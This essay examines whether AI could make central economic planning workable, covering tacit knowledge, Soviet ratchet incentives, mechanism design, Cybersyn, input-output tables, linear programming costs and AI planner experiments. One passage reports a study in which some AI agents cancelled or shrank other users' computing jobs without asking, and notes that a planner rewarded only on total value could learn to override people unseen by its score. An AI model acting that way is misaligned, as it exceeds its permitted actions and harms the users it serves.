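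Somebody still decides what goes into the record. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower. The bank's file might contain a transcript, the accounts and whether the borrower repaid, but leave out the handshake and the pauses, so a system trained on the file couldn't learn from them. Cameras and microphones would capture more of the meeting, so what the system can learn depends partly on how much recording people will accept.

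The bank manager's hunch is also an example of tacit knowledge, which people can't fully put into words or data. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell", and used driving as an illustration. A machine may be able to learn such knowledge from examples, without anyone explaining it; cars, for example, now drive themselves. Many economists had assumed that tacit knowledge could never reach a central office.

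Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found the same thing in an office when they studied customer support agents whose employer gave them an AI tool that had learned from past conversations, including those of the best performers. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that agents who received the tool in their fifth month were resolving about 3.2 problems an hour by their tenth, compared with about 2.6 for agents without it. Novices gained most and the most experienced agents gained little, as one would expect if the tool was passing on what experts already did.

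This is good evidence that software can copy some tacit skill, at least where there are thousands of similar conversations and it is easy to tell whether the problem was solved. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people still do better in rare cases, which offer few examples to learn from, but they expect that advantage to shrink. Skills also need renewing, and if headquarters takes over the decisions that depend on local knowledge, local staff have less reason to acquire that knowledge. The planner may then run out of new examples.

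### Facts that do not exist yet

No sensor can record whether people will like a product that nobody has made. *Competition as a discovery procedure* (Hayek, 2002), a translation of a 1968 lecture, describes competition as a way to discover facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979 even though the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People came to want it partly because it existed. Lange had conceded a version of this point when he wrote that a television industry creates the demand for television sets.

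The Walkman example doesn't quite rule out a planner doing the same, because Morita was himself an authority overruling the data and his own staff. But he was betting one company's money, and other companies were free to make different bets. Most economies depend on many such bets failing. Gmeiner and Harper note that about 40 percent of new consumer products fail, and that only half of the American businesses founded in 2012 lasted five years. In their view, markets do well because losses shut bad projects down quickly.

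A planner could imitate this by funding many small trials, including some it expects to fail, but the better its forecasts usually were, the more wasteful those trials would look. An inventor it turned down would also have no other investor to ask. So a government that wanted discovery under central planning would probably have to reserve money that the planner does not control.

### Why Soviet factories hid what they could make

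A more immediate problem for Soviet planners was that the people who knew what a factory could produce had good reasons not to tell them. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, says that in almost all economic planning, this year's performance helps set next year's target. Like a ratchet, targets go up easily but are hard to bring down.

Bain, Miller and colleagues, in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, describe a manager who receives a fixed bonus for reaching the target and an extra reward for exceeding it. Suppose the bonus is 1,000 roubles, with 10 more for every extra tonne, and each year's target is last year's output plus 3 percent. The factory can make 100 tonnes a year and its first target is 80. A manager who makes 100 tonnes earns 1,200 roubles the first year but nothing the next, because the target rises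 to 103 tonnes. A manager who exactly meets each target earns 1,000 roubles a year for eight years before the target passes 100 tonnes. The country loses 20 tonnes in the first year, while the ministry's records show that the factory met its target.

Former Soviet managers who had emigrated told American researchers in the 1950s that they had understated capacity and asked for more materials than they needed, calling the margin a safety factor. They also employed fixers who worked outside the plan, bartering surplus materials between factories, so the fixers used some local knowledge that the planners did not.

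The incentive to hide capacity depends on how long managers expect to stay. A manager who expects to be transferred in the spring may as well make 100 tonnes now and leave the next target to a successor. Frequent transfers would therefore reduce hiding, but they would also remove managers just as they had learned how the factory worked.

### Rules that make honesty pay

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people do best by telling the truth. Soviet officials tried such a rule in a reform that tied a manager's bonus to the factory's target as well as to how fully the factory met it. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Weitzman, 1976) analysed this reform.

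Say the manager chooses the target and earns 2 roubles for each tonne promised. Each tonne above the promise earns 1 rouble, and each tonne short of it costs 3. A factory that can make 100 tonnes gets these results:

| Tonnes promised | Tonnes made | Bonus in roubles |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 160 |
| 80 | 100 | 180 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 120 | 100 | 180 |

The manager does best by promising 100 tonnes and making 100. The same holds for any capacity, provided a promised tonne earns more than an unpromised tonne and less than the penalty for a missing tonne. This requires the manager to know the capacity fairly well. A manager who isn't sure will promise an amount that balances the risk of falling short against the risk of promising too little.

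The scheme works for one year. If the ministry learns that the factory can make 100 tonnes and sets harsher terms the next year, the ratchet returns. A manager who promises and makes only 80 tonnes gives up 40 roubles now, which is worth doing if honesty would cost more than that later. The ministry could promise never to use the information against the factory, but it would have to keep that promise for years, even while a rich factory collected large bonuses. An AI planner might be better at this than a ministry if people could inspect its rules and nobody could secretly change them. If it could revise the rules whenever it found a better plan, managers would have no more reason to trust it than they had to trust the ministry.

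Auctions can also reward honesty. If two hospitals want the same scanner, the planner can give it to the higher bidder and charge that hospital the lower bid. Neither hospital then gains by misstating what the scanner is worth to it. But a rich hospital can outbid a poor one that has more patients who need the scanner, so the planner first has to decide how much money each hospital should have.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a more general limit in 1983. If a buyer and a seller each know privately what an item is worth to them, and either might value it more, no rule can guarantee both that every worthwhile sale happens and that both sides take part willingly, unless someone else adds money. Ordinary markets face this limit too. A central planner has an advantage here because it could subsidise trades out of taxes or force people to take part, though both methods have drawbacks.

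Rewarding people for honesty doesn't uncover knowledge that they can't express or don't realise is relevant. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) describes a software developer who knows that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it. The developer sees this as a technical detail, so never tells the people responsible for privacy. The developer isn't hiding anything, but a planner can reward true answers only to questions it has thought to ask.

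### When people react to the plan

Accurate and honest data can still mislead a planner, because people may change their behaviour once they know the plan. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas made this argument, now known as the Lucas critique, about the statistical models that governments used to choose economic policy. The models relied on patterns in how people had behaved under old policies, but people would adjust their behaviour to new ones.

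Suppose a planner sees that households usually keep two weeks' supply of rice, and announces that in any future shortage it will ration rice in proportion to past purchases. Families immediately start buying more rice to qualify for a larger ration. The announcement causes a shortage that the planner had no reason to expect from the old figures, even though they were all accurate.

A planner can sometimes adjust a forecast to allow for the effect of publishing it. Suppose that 12,000 cars would cross a bridge on a holiday if nobody published a forecast, and that one driver stays at home for every two cars in the forecast. If the planner predicts 12,000, only 6,000 cross. If it predicts 8,000, then 4,000 drivers stay at home and 8,000 cross, as predicted. To find that number, the planner has to know how drivers respond to its forecasts, and they may respond differently once they have seen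 how the planner uses those forecasts. A superintelligence would probably find such numbers far more often than economists do. It would have the most trouble with new policies, which nobody has yet had the chance to react to.

### Chile's telex network

Chile came closer than most countries to running its industry on live information. In 1971, Salvador Allende's socialist government brought in Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to help run the large part of industry it had taken over. Their system, Project Cybersyn, linked state-run factories by telex (a network of machines for sending typed messages) to a mainframe computer in Santiago. Each factory was supposed to send about a dozen figures every day, including output, stocks of raw materials, energy use and the share of workers absent.

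Cybersyn's software compared each figure with what it expected and flagged anything unusual. The factory got the warning first, and higher officials were told only if the factory failed to solve the problem within an agreed time. Cybersyn calculated no prices, and Beer wanted factories to run themselves as far as possible, so the project only loosely resembles Lange's idea, although Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine* presents it as an heir to that idea.

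In October 1972 truck owners opposed to Allende went on strike, and shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Officials used the telex network around the clock to find out which factories were short of materials, which roads were open and where they could still get trucks. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day, and the government kept some food and fuel moving with the vehicles it had left. This helped the government hold out but did not settle the conflict. The strike ended in early November, after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet.

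During the strike, Cybersyn proved useful because it let people type messages to each other. Its warning software was still incomplete, and its control room was not yet ready. When warnings did start to arrive, they could be late. The manager of a cement plant noticed that coal was running short and travelled to the mine to sort it out. Several days later, Cybersyn warned him of a possible coal shortage. The example illustrates Hayek's argument well, although modern networks would remove that particular delay. The coup of September 1973 ended the project before managers had years to learn how the government used their figures, so we can learn little from Chile about whether they would have kept reporting honestly.

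### Does AI change the answer?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the most careful case that AI can favor central ownership by making local knowledge available to headquarters. In their model, a headquarters and two local managers each decide how much effort to put into a business. When only the manager has the local knowledge, the business does better if she owns her shop, because she then has more reason to learn what her customers want. Once AI can copy her knowledge to headquarters, central ownership may do better, because headquarters can coordinate both shops.

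Their condition compares the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort with the share of that return she could obtain without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to win if that factor is greater than one plus three times that share. For a manager who could get 20 percent of the return on her own, coordination has to raise the return by more than 60 percent. With a smaller gain, either arrangement could win.

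They look mainly at retailing for evidence. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to direct when each shop mixed dough, what it baked and when it gave out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan", its co-founder said. But Mrs. Fields bought flour at market prices and could see what rival shops charged. Walmart's planners also have market prices for almost everything the company buys. Such companies show that central direction can work on a large scale, but they don't answer Mises's question about an economy with no outside prices.

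Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI could also move knowledge from headquarters to local businesses. Headquarters has tacit knowledge of its own, about marketing and supply chains for instance, and a local restaurant owner who could get it from AI would no longer need a franchise. He also doubts that a model of firms supports sweeping conclusions about command economies. Whether knowledge moves mostly toward headquarters or away from it depends partly on who gets access to the strongest systems, and competition and law will affect that access at least as much as the technology does.

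Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, reject the idea that better computing could replace a market. In passages the blog Conversable Economist quotes, they argue that anyone who assumes perfect knowledge and an unchanging world assumes away the problem, along with innovation and growth. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* adds that data are an incomplete substitute for knowledge, because an AI cannot compare the value of different uses of a resource without people's preferences to go on. Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, reply that critics infer too much from their philosophical account of markets, and that advances in technology are relevant to whether planning is feasible.

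Dapprich and Greenwood are right that the answer can't be fixed for all time. An objection that rests on something machines can't do can fail when machines improve, as happened with driving. Boettke and Candela's argument about discovery is more durable, because it concerns facts that nobody, however intelligent, knows yet. It shows that somebody has to experiment, but not necessarily private owners, even though they have a much longer record of doing it well.

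Gmeiner and Harper take a middle position. They think AI seriously weakens the classic arguments of Mises and Hayek, but they still expect a planned economy to do worse than a market. One reason they give is that AI systems cannot clean noisy data well enough, which may not stay true. Their argument about incentives is more convincing. When people can only get ahead through the plan, they will manipulate the information that goes into it. Gmeiner and Harper compare this to motorists who put a mannequin in the passenger seat to use a carpool lane.

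The economist Daron Acemoglu objects to how the question is framed. Writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, he called "AI socialism" a superficial critique of Hayek and pointed to the famine that killed about five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his account, Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as he could. Better data would have made that policy more efficient. Acemoglu thinks markets are also vulnerable to centralisation, because a few technology companies now gather so much information, and he favours regulation to keep it dispersed.

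### Sensors and agents everywhere

Suppose the planner had much more information than any government has, because every machine, shelf and vehicle reported its condition and an AI agent worked in every hospital ward, workshop and school. Missing records would mostly stop being a problem, and agents that worked beside nurses for years would pick up much of their tacit skill. Hayek concluded that a central planner would need to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot". This planner could have a copy of itself on the spot, so no decision would have to wait for a reply from the central government.

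However, the agents might bring the Soviet problem back. If developers train each one to improve its own ward's results, training will favour agents that exaggerate what the ward needs. Scoring them all on the health of the whole city removes that incentive, but makes it harder to tell which agent did well. People would still have private information that no camera picks up. For example, a nurse who doesn't want to move to the new hospital has good reason to tell the planner she would resign, even if she wouldn't.

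Independent measurements make some lies harder to maintain. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told an American diplomat in 2007 that his province's output figures were "man-made", and that he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. A planner could make thousands of such comparisons. It should be suspicious if most factories report output just above their targets, or if goods recorded as plentiful sell for high prices on the black market. But once managers know that it checks their electricity use, some will leave machines running overnight to make inflated output figures look plausible.

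To predict what each person will buy, where they could work and whether they are exaggerating, the planner would need records of their movements, purchases and health, and probably of their conversations. Gmeiner and Harper point out that much of this data is already stored on computers and that only the law prevents it from being shared. A government would have to repeal those protections. Whoever held the data could then use it to stay in power, and a single leak could expose a whole population.

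People also behave differently when they know someone is watching. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013, even though reading them was legal. A planner that watched everything would therefore get a less accurate picture of what people are curious about or unhappy with. It might also discourage discovery, since a new kind of business looks at first like a departure from the plan. Gmeiner and Harper expect a well-designed planning system to detect such departures and, with officials' support, stop them.

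The more detailed a plan is, the more surveillance it needs. To decide how much bread a city should bake, the planner can use sales from a sample of shops without learning customers' names. To assign every resident a job and a flat, it has to know a great deal about each of them, and they have a strong incentive to mislead it. If a government instead gives people money and lets them choose among flats at different rents, it learns what it needs from their choices without having to record their reasons.

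## Calculating a plan for an economy

A planner with accurate figures still has to turn them into orders for every mine, mill and building site, and those orders depend on one another. A hospital needs steel, the steel mill needs coal, and the coal mine needs steel for rails and roof supports. In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed a way to handle this circularity, and most governments now publish tables of the kind he used.

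### Coal, steel and one wrong number

An input-output table shows how much of each product goes into making one unit of every other product. Here is one for an economy that makes only coal and steel, in tonnes:

| | For each tonne of coal | For each tonne of steel |
|---|---|---|
| Coal used | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Steel used | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose households and builders want 90 tonnes of coal and 45 tonnes of steel. Economists call this final demand. The mines have to dig more than 90 tonnes, because industry burns some of the coal before anyone else gets it. Total output has to cover both uses:

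coal = 0.2 × coal + 0.3 × steel + 90

steel = 0.1 × coal + 0.4 × steel + 45

For any number of products, the equations can be written as x = Ax + d, where x lists the outputs, A is the table and d is final demand. Here the only solution is 150 tonnes of coal and 100 of steel. The mines use 30 tonnes of the coal and the steel mills use another 30. The mines also use 15 tonnes of the steel and the mills use 40. This leaves the 90 tonnes of coal and 45 of steel that people want.

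A computer can find these numbers by repeated addition. It starts with final demand, which is 90 tonnes of coal and 45 of steel. Making that much takes 31.5 tonnes of coal and 27 of steel, so the targets rise to 121.5 and 72. The extra output also needs inputs, which raises the targets to about 136 and 86. The gap between the targets and the exact answer roughly halves each round, and after ten rounds both are within a tenth of a tonne. Soviet planners balanced similar accounts by hand, which was too slow to allow many rounds. The results were very poor, according to *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog post from 2016.

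Suppose the table contains a mistake, and a tonne of steel really takes 0.4 tonnes of coal. The planner doesn't know this and orders 150 tonnes of coal and 100 of steel, as before. The mines use 30 tonnes of the coal and the steel mills burn 40, which leaves people with 80, ten fewer than they need. The arithmetic was exact, so a faster computer would not have prevented the shortage. The right orders would have been about 164 tonnes of coal and 102 of steel.

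The planner would notice the mistake when coal stocks ran down, and could then correct the table. It would have more trouble working out why the mills had used so much coal, because the accounts would show the same gap whether a mill needed the coal, wasted it or hid some, as Soviet factories did. Broad categories also cause errors, because "steel" covers hundreds of products and a plan can deliver the right tonnage while the hospital waits for one type of beam.

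### What one more load of steel is worth

The coal and steel table lists one method for making each product and sets no limit on resources, but a real planner has to choose among methods and work with limited resources. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way to do both in 1939 while working on production in the plywood industry, according to *Mathematical Optimization and the Economic Calculation Problem*, from the anarchist think tank C4SS. His method, linear programming, finds the plan with the highest total value within given limits. "Linear" means that doubling an activity doubles both its inputs and its results.

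Suppose a city has 80 truckloads of steel and 120 crew-months of labour to divide between hospital wards and bridges, and has decided how many points each ward and each bridge is worth.

| | Steel (loads) | Labour (crew-months) | Value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ward | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| One bridge | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The best plan is 20 wards and 30 bridges, which uses all the steel and labour and scores 180 points. One more load of steel would raise the best score to 181.5, so the shadow price of steel, the gain from one more load, is 1.5 points. The shadow price of labour is 0.5.

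These shadow prices partly overcome Mises's objection that a planner without a market for steel could not tell which building method was cheaper. Say an engineer proposes a bridge design that takes one load of steel and four crew-months. At the shadow prices, the old design uses resources worth 4 points and the new one uses resources worth 3.5, so the city can tell that it should switch to the new design without anyone buying or selling steel.

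But the shadow prices depend on the points, so even a technical question about bridges can depend on how much people value hospital wards. If the city had valued a ward at 5 points instead of 3, the best plan would still have been 20 wards and 30 bridges, but the shadow price of steel would have been 0.5 and that of labour 1.5. The new bridge would use steel and labour worth 6.5 points, against 4 for the old one, and the city should turn it down.

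Kantorovich avoided setting points by fixing the proportions of the goods, such as three nappies for every towel, and then maximising the number of sets. The statistician Cosma Shalizi objects in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) that somebody still has to choose the proportions. He also credits the method with letting a planner add a limit on pollution like any other limit. The limit's shadow price shows how much production the economy gives up for cleaner air.

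### How long the sums take

Shalizi's essay also contains a well-known estimate of the computing cost. Let n be the number of quantities the planner has to choose, m the number of limits on them, and ε the error it will accept. The best guarantee he knew of was that the number of steps grows in proportion to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

If the number of limits grows in proportion to the number of quantities, n, the computing time grows as n^3.5. A problem a thousand times larger then takes about 30 billion times as long. Accepting a less precise answer saves little time, because the computing time depends only on the logarithm of the allowed error.

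The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983, by the economist Alec Nove's count. In 2012 a good commercial program could calculate a quantity for each of them on a desktop computer in a few minutes. But a plan also has to specify where each product goes, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to a customer in Moscow. A thousand locations would raise the number of quantities to 12 billion. Shalizi generously assumed that the smaller problem would take one second instead of a few minutes, and still found that a single plan for all the locations would take about a thousand years.

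Computers have improved a lot since then. The largest supercomputers of 2026 carry out more than 10^18 operations a second, roughly ten million times as many as a 2012 desktop. If "a few minutes" means three, Shalizi's formula gives these times:

| Locations | Quantities to choose | 2012 desktop | 2026 supercomputer at full efficiency | 2026 supercomputer at 1 percent efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
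| 1 | 12 million | 3 minutes | under a millisecond | 2 milliseconds |
| 1,000 | 12 billion | 180,000 years | about a week | nearly 2 years |
| 1,000,000 | 12 trillion | 6 million billion years | 570 million years | 57 billion years |

Starting from Shalizi's one second instead of three minutes would divide every time by 180. The last column is included because thousands of processors can't easily share this kind of problem unless it splits into nearly separate parts. However, the formula covers the worst case, and real problems are often easier. Better methods and better machines have both reduced solving times. One production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. A superintelligence might find even faster methods, but it would always need time to read the data. A national plan with a thousand locations is therefore no longer absurd,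 but one with a million locations needs a shortcut.

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell proposed a method that relies on the fact that most products are not ingredients of most others. P2P Foundation's *Labour Algorithms* gives the example that nobody uses yogurt to make steel. A full table for 10 million products has 100 trillion entries, but if each product needs a hundred inputs, only a billion entries are nonzero. Twenty rounds of the repeated addition described above would then take about 20 billion multiplications, which a modern desktop can do in seconds.

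In *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* (1990), Cockshott estimated that balancing a plan for a million products would take 10 to 100 billion steps. His program starts by dividing materials among industries at random. It finds the input that most limits each industry's output, moves whatever that industry can't use into a common reserve, and scores each product by how close it comes to its target. It then gives materials from the reserve to the products that fall furthest short and takes some from products doing better than average. In trials on invented economies, the program settled on plans that left materials unused, so Cockshott added random disturbances to keep it from getting stuck on them.

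In a follow-up essay, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi argues that Cockshott had shown only how to add up the resources a plan needs once somebody has chosen the plan. That is slightly unfair, because Cockshott's program also divides up limited materials. But Shalizi is right on the main point, because choosing what to make and how to make it is the part of the calculation that takes the most computation. Cockshott's program takes the targets as given and allows only one industry for each product and one fixed way of making it, so it could not have chosen between the two bridges.

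Later work has removed some of the simplifications. Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, reports that a planner using ordinary hardware can easily handle 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final ones. In his model, each factory reports a curve instead of a fixed recipe, showing, for example, how much milk it needs to make one, two or three pounds of cheese. The planner tracks inventories, makes a new plan every night and judges the plan by whichever need it meets worst. Samothrakis wants the planner to supply only necessities and leave other goods to the market. He also assumes that everyone involved has an interest in cooperating, which was not true of Soviet factory managers.

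In the most pessimistic estimate, the economist Lucas Engelhardt calculated in 2013 that the world's 500 fastest supercomputers would together need 10.5 quintillion years to distribute 80,000 goods among six billion people. Cottrell replied that Engelhardt had used the wrong algorithm, and *Revisiting the Computation Problem* (Cwik and Engelhardt, 2023) returns to the dispute. The task is also an odd one to give a planner, because if people receive money and choose their own groceries, nobody has to calculate how much of each food every person should get.

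Preparing the data can take people far more effort than the calculation. *Optimizing things in the USSR* mentions a Soviet-era researcher who complained of spending 90 percent of his time cleaning data and 10 percent on the model.

### Whole hospitals, uncertain needs and new products

Linear programming assumes that the planner can build any fraction of anything. With 81 loads of steel, the city's best plan was 19.5 wards and 30.75 bridges. If it can build only whole ones, its best plan is 19 wards and 31 bridges, for 181 points. The extra load of steel then adds 1 point instead of the shadow price of 1.5.

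A larger project can make the shadow price much more misleading. Shalizi gives the example of a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which needs a crew, fuel and a runway however few passengers it carries. The planner either runs the flight or doesn't. Choosing which of 50 possible sites should get a hospital involves about a thousand trillion combinations, and each additional site doubles the number. Good programs can rule out most combinations without checking each one, and airlines solve large scheduling problems this way, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every problem of this kind. Markets don't reliably solve these problems either, because high fixed costs tend to produce monopolies, and the first company to enter a market may keep its position even if a rival would have served people better.

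Uncertainty also makes the problem larger. Suppose a district will need either 100 or 300 hospital beds in ten years, with equal odds. A bed costs one unit of money, and each missing bed does harm that people value at four. If the planner builds 200 beds, the average, it spends 200 and expects 200 in harm, for a total of 400. Building 300 beds costs 300 and leaves no shortage, so planning for the average is a mistake. The planner has to compare plans across all the possible futures, and 20 uncertain facts with two outcomes each produce more than a million futures. It also has to decide what to do in each future as the facts become known.

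A new product adds a row and a column to the table, but nobody knows yet what numbers belong in them. Competition between businesses is one way to find out, as Hayek argued. Shalizi adds that if a plan puts every resource to its best current use, nothing is left for development work, much of which fails. This is another reason to keep some money outside the planner's control.

### A planner against two simulated markets

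Simulations can compare a planner and a market under similar conditions, which is impossible with a real country. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) simulated economies with 150 sectors, 140 firms and ten regions. The planner observed demand with an error of about 3 percent, solved x = Ax + d, and tried to bring essential goods up to at least 94 percent of demand. In one market, firms adjusted their output and prices over ten periods. A second market had steadier prices and larger emergency supplies.

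The score was a loss with eleven parts, including unmet needs, inequality, corruption, violations of rights and administrative cost. Across ten economies, the planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the market with larger emergency supplies and 0.31 for the ordinary market. The planner also did best in five further economies, and in another hundred generated as a check. A search found no conditions under which a market would do better, although the results were close when supplies were scarce.

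Fernández Salguero himself says that this does not show planning is better, and gives several reasons. The program assigned firms to sectors at random, and in the economy he examined, 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm. Firms could not move into an empty sector, however high prices there rose, while the planner set a target for every sector. The planner also used the table of which products go into which others, while the firms neither used the table nor bought inputs. The program fixed the planner's rights violations at zero, so no test could detect any abuse by it. The planner also had a special rule for essential goods, which the score rewarded, and the markets had no similar rule.

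The simulation also has an accounting problem, because it compares the planner's total output with final demand. In the coal and steel economy, this would mean counting all 150 tonnes of coal as available to households when industry had already burned 60 of them.

Simulating more economies would not help, because each would have the same unequal rules. Fernández Salguero proposes a fairer test in which firms can enter new sectors, both sides have to obtain their inputs, and outsiders design some of the trials. Until someone runs it, his clearest finding is that his computer solved the equations for 2,600 sectors in 0.008 seconds. That makes it hard to argue that such tables are too big to solve, but the tables leave out firms and politicians.

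### The undecidability argument

Some economists hope to show that no computer could ever do the planner's job. In computing, a problem is undecidable if no program can answer every case of it correctly. Alan Turing found the classic example in 1936, when he showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

*A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, June 2026) translates Mises's ideas about human action into formal logic and outlines an argument that economic calculation has the same limit. The planner must determine whether some feasible use of an economy's resources reaches a chosen target. According to the paper, once the theory includes production, it contains an imaginary economy to match every program and input. If the target can be reached in that economy exactly when the program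 stops, a planner that always answered correctly would solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible.

The paper doesn't prove this result, but describes it as a direction for future work that needs extra assumptions about production. It proves more basic results, for example that every choice has an opportunity cost, and its computer-checked proofs cover only those basic results.

Even a complete proof would be of fairly little use to a real planner. It would show that no single program gets the right answer for every economy the theory covers, including economies invented to imitate computer programs, but not that any particular country's economy is impossible to plan. A real plan has a deadline and a finite number of options, so a computer could in principle check them all, but this might take billions of years. Computing time is therefore a more practical objection than undecidability.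 The argument doesn't favour markets either, because a market that a computer could simulate would have the same limit.

A footnote exempts an omniscient planner, such as a deity, with full insight into what everyone values and "full predictive access to the future". A superintelligence would not be exempt, because it would run on physical computers and the claim is about algorithms on physical machines.

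### AI planners in small economies

A planner can also calculate rules and leave people to decide what to make. The AI Economist, a system that researchers at the software company Salesforce published in its final form in 2022, did this with income tax. Its simulated workers learned by trial and error to gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses, while the planner learned which tax rates raised its score. The workers and the planner had to learn together, because changing the taxes changed how the workers behaved, which in turn changed which taxes scored best. In a simple economy where theory already gives the best tax, the planner found that tax. In the more complicated economy, it scored higher than standard tax formulas, even though some workers learned to pay less tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

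The experiments in which DeepMind's planners divided money among real players were one line of successors. Another was the LLM Economist of 2025, which replaced the simple wood-gathering workers with up to a hundred characters played by language models and based on American census data. Another language model proposed the tax brackets. Unlike the earlier workers, the characters can give reasons for working less, but the simulation can't show whether they respond to a tax as real taxpayers would.

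More recently, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent acting for all users with a team of agents, one for each user, in 77 scenarios where a limited resource had to be shared. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted jobs done overnight on a computing budget too small for all the jobs. With the model Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible value, teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30 percent, and teams whose agents could not achieved 7 percent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32, 12 and 2 percent.

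Many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the share that ever acted fell from 82 percent in teams of four to 25 percent in teams of sixteen. Some models' agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking, though Opus 5's never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it. A planner rewarded only for total value could therefore learn to override people, and the harm would not show in its score.

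Some of the remedies kept a separate agent for every user. Teams serving four or eight users did better than the single agent when they had a leader told to put the most valuable work first, but the largest teams did not. In a simulated clinic, clear instructions about urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. The single agent, which had not received those instructions, reached 84.3 percent. So the teams seem to have needed shared priorities more than a single decision-maker.

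*Worse Together* is good evidence that separate agents can waste a shared resource, but it didn't test a market. The agents could only talk to each other and act, and they had no prices from which to learn that their job was crowding out a more valuable one. The single agent was also far from perfect. The agents had to infer the value of each job from what users told them, and an ordinary program given those values could calculate the best schedule exactly. A superintelligent planner would probably do best to leave the arithmetic to such a program and concentrate on finding out what people need.

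Copies of one system can also get in each other's way because they tend to make the same choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete. Giving each agent in a group a different number raised the average from 6 completed jobs to 7.25 with one model, and from about 5 to 7.25 with another. Giving all nine the same number helped much less, and with one model it made the result worse. A third model made the same choice every time, whatever numbers its agents had. A planner made up of thousands of identical agents would need some similar way to stop them all sending their trucks down the same road.

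### Companies that already plan

Large companies already plan on an enormous scale. According to a review in The Baffler, *The People's Republic of Walmart*, a 2019 book by Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski, argues that socialists should take over these companies' planning methods for a democratically planned economy. The economist Herbert Simon made the factual part of this argument in 1991, when he imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope showed companies as green areas and market transactions as red lines. The visitor would see "large green areas interconnected by red lines" in both the United States and the Soviet Union, because most people work inside organisations and take instructions there.

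But the green areas rely heavily on the red lines, since companies like Walmart use outside prices to plan. A company that makes its own truck parts for 120 dollars can see that a supplier sells them for 100. A company's planning problem is also much smaller than a country's. A large Walmart store carries over 100,000 different items, most of them made by other companies, compared with Nove's 12 million Soviet products.

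A national planner could borrow prices from abroad. The Soviet bloc, for example, based the prices for trade among its members on past world market prices. A planner that ran the whole world would have no outside prices to borrow, so it would have to rely on shadow prices, which are only as good as its own table and objective.

Shalizi adds that companies have an advantage because they can judge their plans by profit. Profit is easy to measure because it leaves out many effects. A company that closes a factory counts the wages it saves and can ignore what happens to the town. A government can't ignore the town, and profit can't be the goal for a whole economy, since one person's income is another's spending. Shalizi later accepted that a planner could have clear objectives other than profit, but any such objective has to come from a political decision.

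Still, markets don't always work better than planning inside a company. From 2008 the American retailer Sears split itself into about 30 units, each with its own profits, which had to bargain with one another for services. Managers fought over advertising space and had little reason to help other units. Sears went bankrupt in 2018, but it had many other problems, so its failure is weak evidence about internal markets. It does show how a badly run company differs from a badly run country, because Sears's customers could shop elsewhere and other retailers could hire its staff.

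A government could try out an AI planner by letting it run a few state-owned companies, while private companies remained free to compete with them, trade with them and hire their workers. If the planner's steel cost more than everyone else's, people could see that from the price without having to understand the plan.

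## Planning a city

A city planner decides what people may build on each piece of land, where streets and pipes run, which routes buses and trains take, and where to put schools, clinics and parks. Many of these decisions outlast production targets. A steel mill can change its output next month, but when Londoners rebuilt after the fire of 1666, they largely followed the medieval street lines because the owners of the burnt plots kept their rights to them. A planner gets few chances to correct a bad layout, so an AI planner needs to know which parts of a city it can safely optimise.

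### Buses are easier than housing

The physicist Luís Bettencourt (2014) sorted urban problems by how quickly they develop and how easily a city can measure success. Some of his examples are:

| Problem | Time over which it develops | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Buses and subways | Minutes | Simple |
| Fires | Minutes | Simple |
| Roads, pipes and cables | Days | Simple |
| Chronic diseases | Decades | Simple |
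| Public housing | Years to decades | Complex |
| Education | Decades | Complex |

A feedback control system measures something, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. This suits problems that change quickly and are simple to measure. If the gap between two buses grows too long, a dispatcher can send an extra bus without knowing what caused the gap. Bettencourt took the idea from a self-driving car built without a model of human behaviour. The car could manage without one because other drivers do foolish things over a few seconds, and it could brake within milliseconds. A city can therefore automate many daily services without anything close to a superintelligence.

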